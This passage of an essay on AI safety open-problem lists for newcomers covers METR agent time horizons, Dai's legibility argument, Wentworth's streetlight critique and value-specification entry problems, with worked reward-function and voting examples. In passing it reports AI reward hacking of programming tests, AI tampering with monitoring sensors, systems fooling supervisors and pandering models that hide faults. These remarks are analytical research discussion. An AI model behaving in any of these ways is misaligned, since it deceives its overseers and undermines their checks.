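| Test of success | Partly a matter of judgement | Checkable answers |

METR's professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average. They might finish a beginner's two-week problem in two or three days, in which case an agent could solve most A problems. But an explanation of what method a network has learned is harder to score than a piece of software, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

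An agent that succeeds half the time can also have very different odds on different problems. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to the model's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Before working on a problem for two weeks, a newcomer could give it to an agent to find out which group it falls into.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. If that rate holds, public models will go from 27 hours to 80, the top of Nanda's range,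 in about five and a half months. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift that date by only about four months.

AI models are less able to do some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Developers can train a model by reward when a program can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

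A quick, automatic test makes a problem suitable for beginners, but also for AI agents. If a list contains only well-scoped problems, experienced researchers will increasingly be able to have agents solve them overnight. Problems that need judgement will keep their research value for longer, but beginners find it hard to judge their own answers to them.

### Training value and research value

So a beginner now has to ask separately what a project will teach them and what it will add to the field. A beginner can still learn from list sorting by doing the thinking themselves, but if they let an agent do all the work, they get little practice and no new result.

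One reason to take the practice seriously is that employers interviewed by MATS Research expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years and more for research taste, which is the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. They said experienced engineers got much more out of AI agents than junior ones, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent what to fix. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone had to rewrite it later.

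Employers still mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and a project from an open-problem list is reasonable preparation for that. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. A list gives little practice at this, because somebody else has already chosen the question. These expectations are forecasts, and a reader who asked how well the predictions in an earlier MATS report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, but that they seemed to have been right about the general direction.

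The report's recommendations are for organisations, but some advice for beginners follows from them. A first project should be one where the learner can find mistakes, including an agent's. With the sorting problem, for example, a learner could ask an agent to explain how the network works, then test the explanation on lists where the next number is exactly six higher than the last, the case that didn't fit Qi and Zhong's account. If the agent's explanation mentions no exceptions, the learner has found something to investigate. After one or two such exercises, the learner would probably gain more from a question of their own, ideally one that a more experienced person also wants answered and so has a reason to read about.

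ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is an example of such a project. AI wrote practically all of the code, and the ideas for the analysis came from working with it. METR had already published its data, so the project didn't require training a model or collecting more. It began by questioning an assumption that most readers of METR's chart pass over, that the human completion times are known exactly. By the end, ErnestScribbler and the AI still couldn't tell from the public data whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the doubling time could change, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to find out.

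## Do problem lists steer newcomers towards the wrong work?

A list that gets many people started could still do harm by sending them to the wrong problems. In November 2025, Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that even good work on the wrong problem can leave the world worse off than no work at all.

Dai calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which is different from being legible to a newcomer. The sorting problem on Nanda's list is very clear to a student who can program, but few government ministers will ever have an opinion about it. His argument goes as follows:

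1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand is visibly unsolved.
2. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time for the problems leaders don't understand, which won't hold anything up.
4. People who want to prevent an existential catastrophe should therefore work on the obscure problems, and above all on making them understandable.

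Suppose researchers will solve a clear problem in ten years and an obscure one in twelve. Leaders wait only for the clear one, so they deploy AI two years too early. If extra volunteers solve the clear problem in eight years, leaders deploy four years too early. But if somebody persuades the leaders that the obscure problem matters, they wait twelve years. This is why Dai thinks making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

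Dai adds that problems obscure to leaders are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who then neglect them. This part of his argument matters most for open-problem lists, because nobody can write a difficulty rating and starter code for a problem that researchers haven't noticed. If Dai is right, the lists will tend to contain the problems that least need more people.

Dai collected examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* after many readers asked for them. One is that human morality often grows out of contests for status, which amplify random parts of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. An AI that learned its values from people could learn those amplified values too. Another is that AI may give people enormous power, for instance over a space colony, and the power may corrupt them or reveal what they were already like. A third is that AI systems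 may manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it. None of these problems comes with a test of success, and a beginner would struggle to say what a finished project on any of them would look like.

### Do leaders wait?

Several readers doubted that leaders hold back when they can see an unsolved problem. One called this idea "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Jailbreaks are broader evidence for the same doubt, because every major developer knows about them and companies still release models that people can jailbreak.

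These cases are evidence against a strong form of the assumption, that any well-understood problem is enough to stop a release. They are weaker evidence of what leaders would do with a model they believed could cause a catastrophe, since neither Grok's outburst nor an ordinary jailbreak was on that scale. Another reader predicted that competition would push leaders into deploying even a system with a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

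The answer changes what a researcher should do. If competition will make leaders deploy in year six regardless, work that solves the clear problem by then makes the deployed system safer without changing the deployment date.

Dai replied that his argument still holds if we apply it only to problems that delay releases. His examples include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand and one that says it wants to cause human extinction. The narrower argument is reasonable, but it excludes most of the problems a beginner would find on a list. No company is delaying a release until someone explains how a small transformer sorts numbers or adds error bars to five benchmarks.

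Work on jailbreak defences comes closer to speeding up deployment, because a company might release a model sooner if it had a good defence. But a newcomer is much more likely to break a defence than to invent one that works, and a broken defence gives leaders a reason to wait. One commenter argued similarly that if attacks keep succeeding and defences keep failing across the subfield, the results support a more cautious policy. So the objection that listed work speeds up deployment is weak for first projects, though stronger for what people go on to do in the following ten years.

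Dai started from such a case. He had often said he wanted more philosophers in alignment, but he felt bad, without knowing why, when he heard that one of them, Joe Carlsmith, was joining Anthropic. A reader objected that nobody would delay dangerous AI because of a poor model spec (the document that sets out how a company's models should behave), so without Carlsmith the AI would arrive just as fast and the spec would be worse. That seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that some work on value specification is visible to leaders and unlikely to make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

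### Clear problems as preparation for obscure ones

In a footnote, Dai reports a counterargument he attributes to Paul Christiano, that some obscure problems have clear ones as prerequisites. Researchers may have to learn how to align today's models before they can find methods that keep working on far more capable ones. Christiano's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which people could study on existing systems while building knowledge and skills for the harder task.

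In the example with dates, suppose nobody can start on the obscure problem until the clear one is solved, and it then takes two years. Solving the clear problem in eight years instead of ten also brings the obscure solution forward, from year twelve to year ten. Leaders still deploy two years too early, but the extra help hasn't widened the gap. Dai questions whether the dependence is real, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The first question has to be answered separately for each problem. Learning to read attention patterns is plausibly a prerequisite for detecting deception inside a model, but it is hard to see how it prepares anyone to decide whose values an AI should follow.

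One commenter suggested that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to make others understand it. Another said the disagreement was partly about audiences. Many technical researchers think executives and policymakers still don't understand the problems they work on. If they are right, much interpretability work would count as the kind of effort Dai wants.

The sceptic who named the halt assumption also raised the possibility that legibility tracks importance fairly well. Many neglected problems might then be neglected for good reason, and Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent ones. The history of reward hacking partly supports both views. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had to illustrate it with an imaginary cleaning robot, but by 2026 Casper and colleagues could describe a real system that exploited the scoring of its programming tests. As Dai's view suggests,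 the problem was important before it was easy to see. But it became easy to see without a campaign, once systems were capable enough to show it, and some people expect the same of other obscure problems. Problems about values may not follow this pattern, because users might be satisfied with a model that slowly changes what they care about, whereas exploiting a test leaves evidence in the code.

One commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. The usual answer is that good things are still good, though the commenter didn't fully endorse it. Dai replied that this answer would also excuse research that makes AI more capable, since that too is dangerous only if somebody deploys the result too early. The commenter thought capabilities research was different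 because it builds the dangerous thing directly. Both have a point, but an argument against useful work needs good evidence about how others will respond, and the evidence about leaders is mixed.

The same commenter objected more directly that work on clear problems often makes the obscure ones worse. The main example was again reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a model that has learned to pander to people hides its remaining faults from them.

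### Searching under the streetlight

Lists also select problems that are easy to start, and those may not be the ones that matter. This worry is milder, and it doesn't depend on how leaders behave. Nanda acknowledged that he had focused on "concrete problems where I think it'd be easiest to get traction", and he invited people with research experience to contact him for more nuanced advice.

Wentworth made the strongest version of this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the park where he lost them is dark. He thinks researchers who choose easy problems win out in the field over those who work on "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival".

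Wentworth's explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence available to people is misleading. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. He produces some toy results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. In Wentworth's view, Bob has done nothing for the real problem. But funders can see Bob's results and can't easily measure his effect on humanity's survival, so over time the field fills up with people like Bob.

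A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable sensors, has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier. She comes up with a reason only afterwards, such as that the easier version will still be useful.

Bailey's spreadsheet contains a small example of the selection Wentworth describes. People recorded more work on the algorithmic problems than on those about toy language models, although Nanda had said the algorithmic problems were less useful.

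Interpretability had already faced a similar complaint. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) remarked that researchers studied induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, because they were easy to study. He also argued that ordinary prompting was far more likely than interpretability to uncover deception in a model.

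The talk *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* criticises researchers for evaluating language models with questionnaires about their values. Such tests are convenient, but the answers may differ greatly from what an AI agent does when it has the means to act. The shortest project on Hobbhahn's list tests for this gap, so a well-chosen list can also lead people to check the convenient method.

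#### Replies from people who do the easier work

A critical review under Wentworth's post argues that much of what he describes is people correctly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer had argued a year earlier that this becomes a mistake only when people ignore relevance. Solving a simplified version first is a standard technique in mathematics and engineering, provided someone eventually returns to the full problem. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard core of alignment, so most of them must be wrong, and a newcomer who follows one of them may spend years on something irrelevant. The reviewer thought that researchers had stuck with doomed approaches about as often as they had settled for easy ones.

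Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Gao also compared interpretability to language models at the time of GPT-2, when nobody knew whether they were a step towards general intelligence or an amusing dead end. Wentworth replied that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular, which is worse than just having a lot of it. He made an exception for interpretability. He thought most of that work was poor too, but that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as many years as it seemed to have.

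That concession matters because the best-known list for beginners is in interpretability. The objection is then about speed, and it would also apply to a slow theoretical programme.

### Separating the claims

The complaint that lists misdirect newcomers assumes that lists change what newcomers work on, that the listed work is less valuable, and that newcomers would otherwise do the more valuable work. All three claims must be true for a list to harm the field in this way, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

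Lists change which problem some people choose. Qi and Zhong took their sorting project from Nanda's list, and others signed up in the spreadsheet. But a person who opens a list of 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability has probably chosen the subfield already. The evidence on the choice of subfield comes from Charbel-Raphaël's count of junior researchers' projects. Richard Ngo strongly rejected Charbel-Raphaël's critique, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, but the count led him to agree that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. The count can't show that lists were responsible. Experiments that need few resources, free courses and the interests of available mentors all push newcomers the same way, and Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on lists.

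Comparing newcomers' projects before and after a list appears could help show whether lists influence what they work on. If the share of projects on evaluations rose sharply after Hobbhahn's list appeared in March 2025, and subfields without a new list saw no such rise, the list would be a plausible cause, but so would growing demand for evaluators.

It is harder to establish that the listed work is less valuable. Wentworth says he takes this as given and links to other posts for the arguments, so his account explains how a field could drift towards easy problems but does not show that alignment research has. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues measured the influence of interpretability work by studying citations, surveying language-processing researchers and classifying 556 papers by hand. Researchers cited interpretability work often, considered it important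 and used it to propose many new methods. But the most influential papers from outside the subfield cited its findings without being driven by them.

This is decent evidence that interpretability had a real but limited influence on language research by 2024. It doesn't measure effects on safety, where a single method that reliably caught deception could matter more than hundreds of unused papers. Opinions about which problems are worth working on have also changed. Nanda retired his list in 2024, and two years later Cammarata gave reasons to return to the study of single neurons. For a first project, the value of the result may matter less than what the newcomer can do afterwards, which none of these sources measures.

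The least supported claim is that newcomers would do the more valuable work if they didn't have a list. Wentworth's story counts against it, since Alice went straight to a hard problem and left a few months later. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and that training can't replace years of technical study. If so, a typical graduate without a list would probably do some other easy project or none. The critical reviewer says Wentworth misjudged the technical background of people in the MATS programme, and had earlier pointed out that alignment already has dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning. If most of them also work on easy problems, as Wentworth's view implies, skill alone isn't enough to get people working on the core problems.

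Dai's problems are no easier to take up. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that protecting people from AI persuasion may first require understanding how philosophy makes progress, which could take decades. He worries that a movement to solve such problems would make people overconfident unless it admitted early that they may not be solvable in time without a long pause in AI development. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked for more philosophers to explain these problems to researchers, decision-makers and the public rather than attack them directly, because direct attempts are very hard and probably not the best use of their time. Explaining a problem well is a more realistic task for a capable newcomer than solving it, though someone who understands the problem still needs to check the explanation.

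For most beginners, then, a list probably displaces little other work. The loss could be larger for the few who might otherwise do something else. One physics PhD student commented under Wentworth's post that they wanted to contribute to alignment and had a record of solving problems they weren't trained for, but could find no lead except applying to MATS, and feared they would end up doing streetlight research. A philosophy graduate who could write clearly about conflicts between people's values may find 200 problems about the insides of networks and no comparable list for their own subject. Nobody has counted how many such people there are or what they went on to do.

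## Which entry problems for value specification already exist?

A philosophy graduate looking for a first project on what AI should aim at might start with *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*, a forum post from October 2025 that covers 22 lists of research projects. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the lists is about value specification, while four are about interpretability, three about evaluations and three about governance. The other twelve include lists on machine unlearning, security among groups of AI agents, and emergent misalignment. The count of 22 includes one list that appears only as a quoted abstract and excludes Nanda's, which the compiler describes in a note as fairly outdated.

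Two of those twelve problems come fairly close to value specification. One is about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, which matters most when someone has already given the AI the wrong goal. The other is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which takes its rewards as given. A newcomer could work on either without asking what the goal should be.

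Counting by title can miss relevant problems in general lists, such as Anthropic's entry on flawed rewards. The compiler also leaves out most work from before 2024, including a list Wei Dai wrote for philosophers in 2019. Joar Skalse's problems about reward functions are missing too, although they best match what a beginner needs. So the count of zero is better evidence of what a newcomer will find than of what exists.

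By contrast, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 research agendas under "Value is fragile and hard to specify", one of its 13 problems. Only goals that fail to carry over to new situations (29) and superintelligent systems that fool their supervisors (26) have more. An agenda is listed under a problem if it could help with it, so some of the 24 may have another main purpose. Even so, plenty of researchers have plans for work on value specification.

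In *list of good ai safety project ideas*, an older forum thread, someone offered an agenda on "deconfusing human values" that they weren't pursuing themselves. An agenda isn't an entry problem, though, because a beginner still has to find a piece of it small enough to finish.

Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* sets out seven broad questions, such as which learning methods are guaranteed to find a good specification of a goal. Answering that would require a definition of "good" and a separate proof for each method. The last post in the series has much smaller questions, which Skalse calls "shovel-ready".

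### What Skalse's problems are about

Developers often can't write down a reward function for what they want, so they have a system learn one from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. People can do the same thing for different reasons, so several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of how people act on their preferences, this ambiguity does no harm if the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. That guarantee does not hold in a new environment. They also found that a small error about how the environment works, or about how much the person cares about the future, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Researchers therefore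 need to know when two reward functions are interchangeable, and whether they remain so when the environment changes.

These questions are set in a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent making a sequence of choices. At each step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, which leads to a next state s′. For example, a delivery robot might be in the lobby, take the lift and arrive on the second floor. The lift may stop at the wrong floor, so a transition function gives the probability of each next state. The reward function assigns a number, R(s, a, s′), to each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, which may be random.

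Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later counts as 8.1. The score of a policy π is its average total reward after discounting:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. Two reward functions order policies in the same way if, for every pair of policies, both functions score the same policy higher or both score the two policies equally.

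Some changes to a reward function never affect this ordering. Doubling every reward is one. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adjusts the reward for every step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the lobby has potential 0, the second floor has potential 10, and γ is 0.9. Going up adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Coming down adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it happens one step later. The robot therefore gains nothing by riding up and down. Over any endless route, the adjustments cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy that starts there.

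A third change, called S′-redistribution, depends on the transition function. If an action can lead to several states, we can move reward from one of them to another, as long as the average reward for that action stays the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions rank policies the same way in a single known world exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

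### Two reward functions that agree in every world

Skalse found a small example showing that two reward functions can agree under every possible transition function even if they differ by more than potential shaping and positive multiplication. It was natural to guess that only these two changes would remain, because S′-redistribution is the only other change and it depends on the transition function.

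Take three different states, s0, s1 and s2, and one action, a. Each reward function pays only for taking a in s0, and the amount depends on where the agent ends up:

| Step | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| From s0 to s1 by action a | 1 | 0.5 |
| From s0 to s2 by action a | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any other step | 0 | 0 |

R1 favours s1 and R2 favours s2, but the agent can only choose whether to take a, not which of the two states follows. If a leads to s1 with probability 0.7 and to s2 with probability 0.3, then each time the agent takes a in s0, it earns on average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 under R1 and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 under R2. Under both, a policy scores higher the more often it takes a in s0, with later occasions discounted.

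The same reasoning works for any probabilities. Let a lead to s1 with probability p and to s2 with probability q, and let N(π) be the average discounted number of times that policy π takes a in s0. The scores are then

J₁(π) = (p + 0.5q) · N(π)

J₂(π) = (0.5p + q) · N(π)

If p or q is above zero, both brackets are positive, so R1 and R2 both rank policies by N(π). If p and q are both zero, every policy scores zero under both. R1 and R2 therefore rank policies the same way in every world, whatever the discount factor or starting state.

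To finish the refutation, we must show that potential shaping and multiplication can't turn R1 into R2. Both reward functions give 0 to any step that leads from a state back to itself, so potential shaping must add nothing to such a step. This means that γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, and since γ is less than 1, Φ(s) has to be 0. This holds for every state, so potential shaping can't change anything here. Multiplication alone can't turn R1 into R2 either, because the same number would have to turn 1 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 1.

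In any single world, S′-redistribution closes this gap. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, R1 averages 0.85 and R2 averages 0.65, so multiplying R1 by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76, makes the averages equal, and redistribution removes the remaining difference. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.6 and 0.9, so the multiplier is 1.5. The ordering of policies stays the same across worlds even though the multiplier changes.

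Skalse's open question is exactly when two reward functions order policies in the same way under every transition function. An answer would be a condition that anyone could check for a given pair of reward functions, with a proof that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The answer would also help researchers build a stricter measure of the distance between two reward functions. The existing STARC metrics, developed by Skalse and colleagues, give a distance of zero exactly when both functions rank policies the same way for one transition function and one discount factor. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), STARC distances also give upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, which is roughly how much an agent could lose by pursuing the wrong reward. A stricter metric would cover a robot that learns in one building and works in another,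 but nobody can build it without knowing which pairs of reward functions should have distance zero.

A beginner can explore the question on paper by replacing 0.5 with other numbers. Any positive number works. Zero fails because, if a always leads to s1, R1 gives a reward of 1 for each visit while R2 gives 0 and ranks all policies equally. A negative number fails more badly. With −0.5 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the average reward is −0.05 under R1 and 0.55 under R2, so they rank policies in opposite orders.

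The agreement is also fragile. Suppose that both reward functions also give a reward of 1 for some action b elsewhere, and the probabilities for a are again 0.7 and 0.3. A policy that takes a in s0 once, on the first step, scores 0.85 under R1 and 0.65 under R2. A policy that takes b instead, with a discounted count of 0.75, scores 0.75 under both, so the policy with a ranks higher under R1 but lower under R2. A general answer has to identify which pairs of reward functions still agree after such additions.

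The question appears to still be open. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) studies the reverse question, in which the reward functions vary and the worlds stay fixed. It treats two transition functions as equivalent if they make the same actions best for every reward function. The definition has three versions, in which the reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the next state as well.

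### The rest of Skalse's list

Skalse also asked when two reward functions have the same optimal policies under every transition function. Skalse conjectured that this happens only when they also agree about all the other policies. The conjecture excludes reward functions whose optimal policies don't depend on the transition function.

One reader briefly suggested a counterexample, which works as follows with numbers added. Let γ be 0.25. In s0, action a always gives a reward of 100, b gives 1 and c gives 0. All other rewards are 0. The discounted rewards after the current step total at most 100 × (0.25 + 0.25² + …), or about 33. Choosing b can therefore never yield more than about 34, so a is always best in s0. In the other states, the best action is whichever gets the agent back to s0 soonest, which depends on the transition function, so the exception doesn't apply.

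Swapping the rewards for b and c leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every world, because they never use b or c. But the original and swapped reward functions rank always taking b and always taking c in opposite orders. The conjecture is therefore false as stated, and the reader proposed excluding policies that can never be optimal. This is a good example of a short feedback loop for a beginner, since the flaw takes one idea to find and a few lines to check.

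Skalse also wondered whether this question has a short answer. If it doesn't, complexity theorists could still study how much computation it takes to compare two reward functions in this way.

Other items on the list are larger. One is to extend existing theorems to worlds with several agents, or where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Another is to compare reward functions with other ways of stating a goal. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express "press button A a finite number of times", which no reward function can, but it can't rank button A above B and B above C, as a reward function can. A third is to work out how to act on conflicting evidence about what people prefer. Nine shorter proposals follow, some barely worked out. One is to find out whether agents that care less about the distant future are easier to correct, and another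 is just to find new questions about Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise it.

The worked example needs only basic probability and algebra. For the open questions, a newcomer should also know linear algebra, some geometry of convex shapes and how to write a proof. Skalse briefly explains several useful tools, including the occupancy measure, which lists how often a policy takes each possible step, with later steps discounted. A policy's score is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that step, so many questions about policies become questions about shapes and directions. In the example above, N(π) is the sum of the entries for steps that begin with action a in s0.

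Skalse gave no time estimates for the individual problems, but thought the whole theory might be nearly complete in one to three years with a bit more attention, not counting help from strong AI proof assistants. AI systems now prove difficult theorems, so trying an agent first makes sense here too.

Feedback is harder to arrange because Skalse invited other people to take over the problems and expected to spend at least about the next two years away from this area, working on AI systems with guaranteed safety. A proof needs less of a mentor's time than an open-ended experiment because any specialist can check it, though a correct theorem can still be useless.

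Like Anthropic's entry on flawed rewards, the theory takes the standard as given. It can show whether a system has learned a particular person's reward function closely enough, but not whose preferences the system should learn or whether those preferences are good.

### Wei Dai's questions for philosophers

In 2019 Dai suggested that philosophers might be staying out of alignment because they didn't know how many of its problems were philosophical, and he wrote *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* to show them. Under one of its nine headings, Dai asks how people should share the benefits of advanced AI, and whether people who lived in the past have any claim to them. Another heading covers how an AI should combine its users' preferences, and a third covers what counts as correct philosophical reasoning and how to build it into an AI.

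Most of these questions are one line long. The closest to an entry problem is under "metaethical policing", where Dai asks what a given alignment proposal assumes about the nature of morality. A philosophy student could choose one proposal, such as coherent extrapolated volition, and write out its assumptions in a few weeks. One assumption is that there is a fact about what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. But Dai gives no finished example, so the student would have to guess how thorough to be and what would count as a good result.

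Commenters agreed little about the problems. One also wanted help from philosophers, but had a list that barely overlapped with Dai's. Its main item was to clarify what it means for a system to have goals. Dai and this commenter then argued about whether utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them, already explain this well enough. Another commenter thought that several of Dai's headings, including the nature of normativity, were finished subjects with disappointing answers, and that people sent to work on them would end up as "sad miners". Someone else welcomed the list but wanted more detail on each point to help philosophers get started.

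Six years later, a few philosophers had told Dai that the list was helpful or that they would think about working on some of it, but he knew of no concrete follow-ups. A philosopher replied that people such as William MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith had worked on several of these topics. Dai answered that, as far as he knew, neither worked on alignment anywhere near full time. Philosophers have made some progress on these topics, but there is no sign that the list caused it.

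The emergent misalignment list had much more visible follow-up in under two years than Dai's 2019 list has had. The comparison is uneven, because the emergent misalignment experiments were cheap and came with code, whereas philosophers gave Dai several reasons for staying away that better starting materials wouldn't remove. Still, Dai's list didn't give readers what they needed to start work right away.

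### Arbital's diamond problem

Arbital, the site where Christiano described narrow and ambitious aims, also has pages on value identification, the problem of getting an advanced AI to recognise which outcomes are valuable. Yudkowsky wrote much of this material, which breaks the subject into named difficulties and illustrates them with thought experiments.

One thought experiment leaves out ethics. Suppose a machine has all the computing power it could need, and we want it to make as much diamond as possible. People agree that diamond is made of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. How would we write the goal so that the machine pursues actual diamond?

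The goal is hard to specify because it has to refer to something in the machine's model of the world, and that model can change. A programmer might define diamond using a model in which atoms are the smallest things. If the machine later adopts a better theory, in which atoms are made of smaller parts, its new model may contain nothing that matches the definition. Rewarding the machine for what its sensors report doesn't solve this, because the machine could make the sensors report diamond that isn't there.

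The diamond problem separates two difficulties very well. Anyone who can't specify diamond shouldn't expect to specify human welfare. As a first project, it has the same fault as Goldbach's conjecture, and people would also have to agree on what a successful design looks like before they could recognise one. A newcomer could build a toy version in which a small agent switches from one model of its world to a more detailed one, and test whether its goal survives. Arbital's pages explain why the problem is hard, but the newcomer would have to design that experiment alone.

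### Teaching a model to make moral decisions

Some machine-learning researchers start from existing ethical theories instead. Hendrycks, who was lead author on the 2021 list of unsolved problems, later co-wrote a post about which of these areas matter most for preventing an existential catastrophe. Two of the areas belong to value specification.

Research on moral decision-making covers models that represent things people value for their own sake, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, and act on them. The post contrasts these with task preferences, such as which of two book summaries someone likes better. Friendship would probably still matter in a world that AI has transformed, but task preferences may mean little there. Training on task preferences also tends to make models generally more capable, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks wanted safety research to avoid that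 side effect.

One proposal is an automated moral parliament, in which several ethical theories have seats and vote on what the AI should do. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to break a promise to one person to help two others. A theory based on welfare has 45 seats and votes yes. A theory based on duties has 35, a theory based on good character has 20, and both vote no. The AI keeps the promise by 55 votes to 45. If six seats move from duties to welfare, it breaks the promise by 51 to 49. A beginner could program this in a day and measure how often small changes in the seats reverse a decision, but the results wouldn't show how many seats each theory deserves.

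The other area, value clarification, means building AI systems that do original moral philosophy. When the post appeared, its summary of current research on this was "Nothing." Both areas got the top rating for importance and for neglect. Moral decision-making got two dots out of three for tractability, and value clarification got one.

The post also acknowledges that some people think models should learn what humans do, not what abstract theories recommend, and that others think ethics is too unsettled to hand over to a machine. Good work in moral decision-making also calls for a course or two in normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong. Few machine-learning researchers have taken one, so the post warns that they might produce influential but poor work.

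Readers looking for specific projects have to go back to the 2021 list. Most of the future research the post describes would take more than a year or two. But some of the work already under way was small enough for a beginner, such as training a model to predict which situations will divide people's moral opinions. Scoring the predictions against a survey would test whether the model can foresee a disagreement, but the developers would still have to decide what the AI should do about it.

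### Disagreements as voting problems

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has long dealt with such disagreements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argued that alignment researchers should use it. They ask which people should judge a model's answers, what kind of feedback to collect from them, and how to combine conflicting judgements. The same questions arise when developers want a constitution, a set of principles a model is meant to follow, to represent many people.

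This approach can turn part of a moral dispute into mathematics. Suppose 100 people rank three possible chatbot answers from best to worst. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 55–45 |
| A against C | A wins 55–45 |
| B against C | B wins 100–0 |

A beats each of the others, so a rule that always respects majorities would choose A. But developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fit a single scoring function to all the comparisons. The standard version assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores. When people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. B has 45 + 100 = 145 wins, A has 55 + 55 = 110, and C has 45, so the method chooses B.

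This small calculation proves that the method can overrule a majority, but that doesn't make the method wrong. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45 people rank A last, and many would call B the fairer answer. The calculation makes the tradeoff clear, but someone still has to decide whether following the majority matters more than avoiding an option that many people rank last.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research of this type, including proofs that some alignment methods violate properties people want from a voting rule. It also warns that classical social choice misses some distinctive features of alignment. One difference is that an election has a fixed set of candidates, while a chatbot can give countless answers and each person judges only a few of them.

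A natural project for a mathematically minded newcomer is to choose one training method and one desirable property, then prove that the method always has the property or find a case where it doesn't. The example above used three answers and two groups of people. Finding a pair that nobody has settled requires some knowledge of the literature, and Conitzer and colleagues' questions are too broad to provide such a pair.

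### How they do on the checklist

The table scores the most promising problem from each source, or the whole collection where no single problem stands out.

| What a beginner needs | Skalse's question about ordering policies | Dai's list for philosophers | Arbital's diamond problem | Moral decision-making | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
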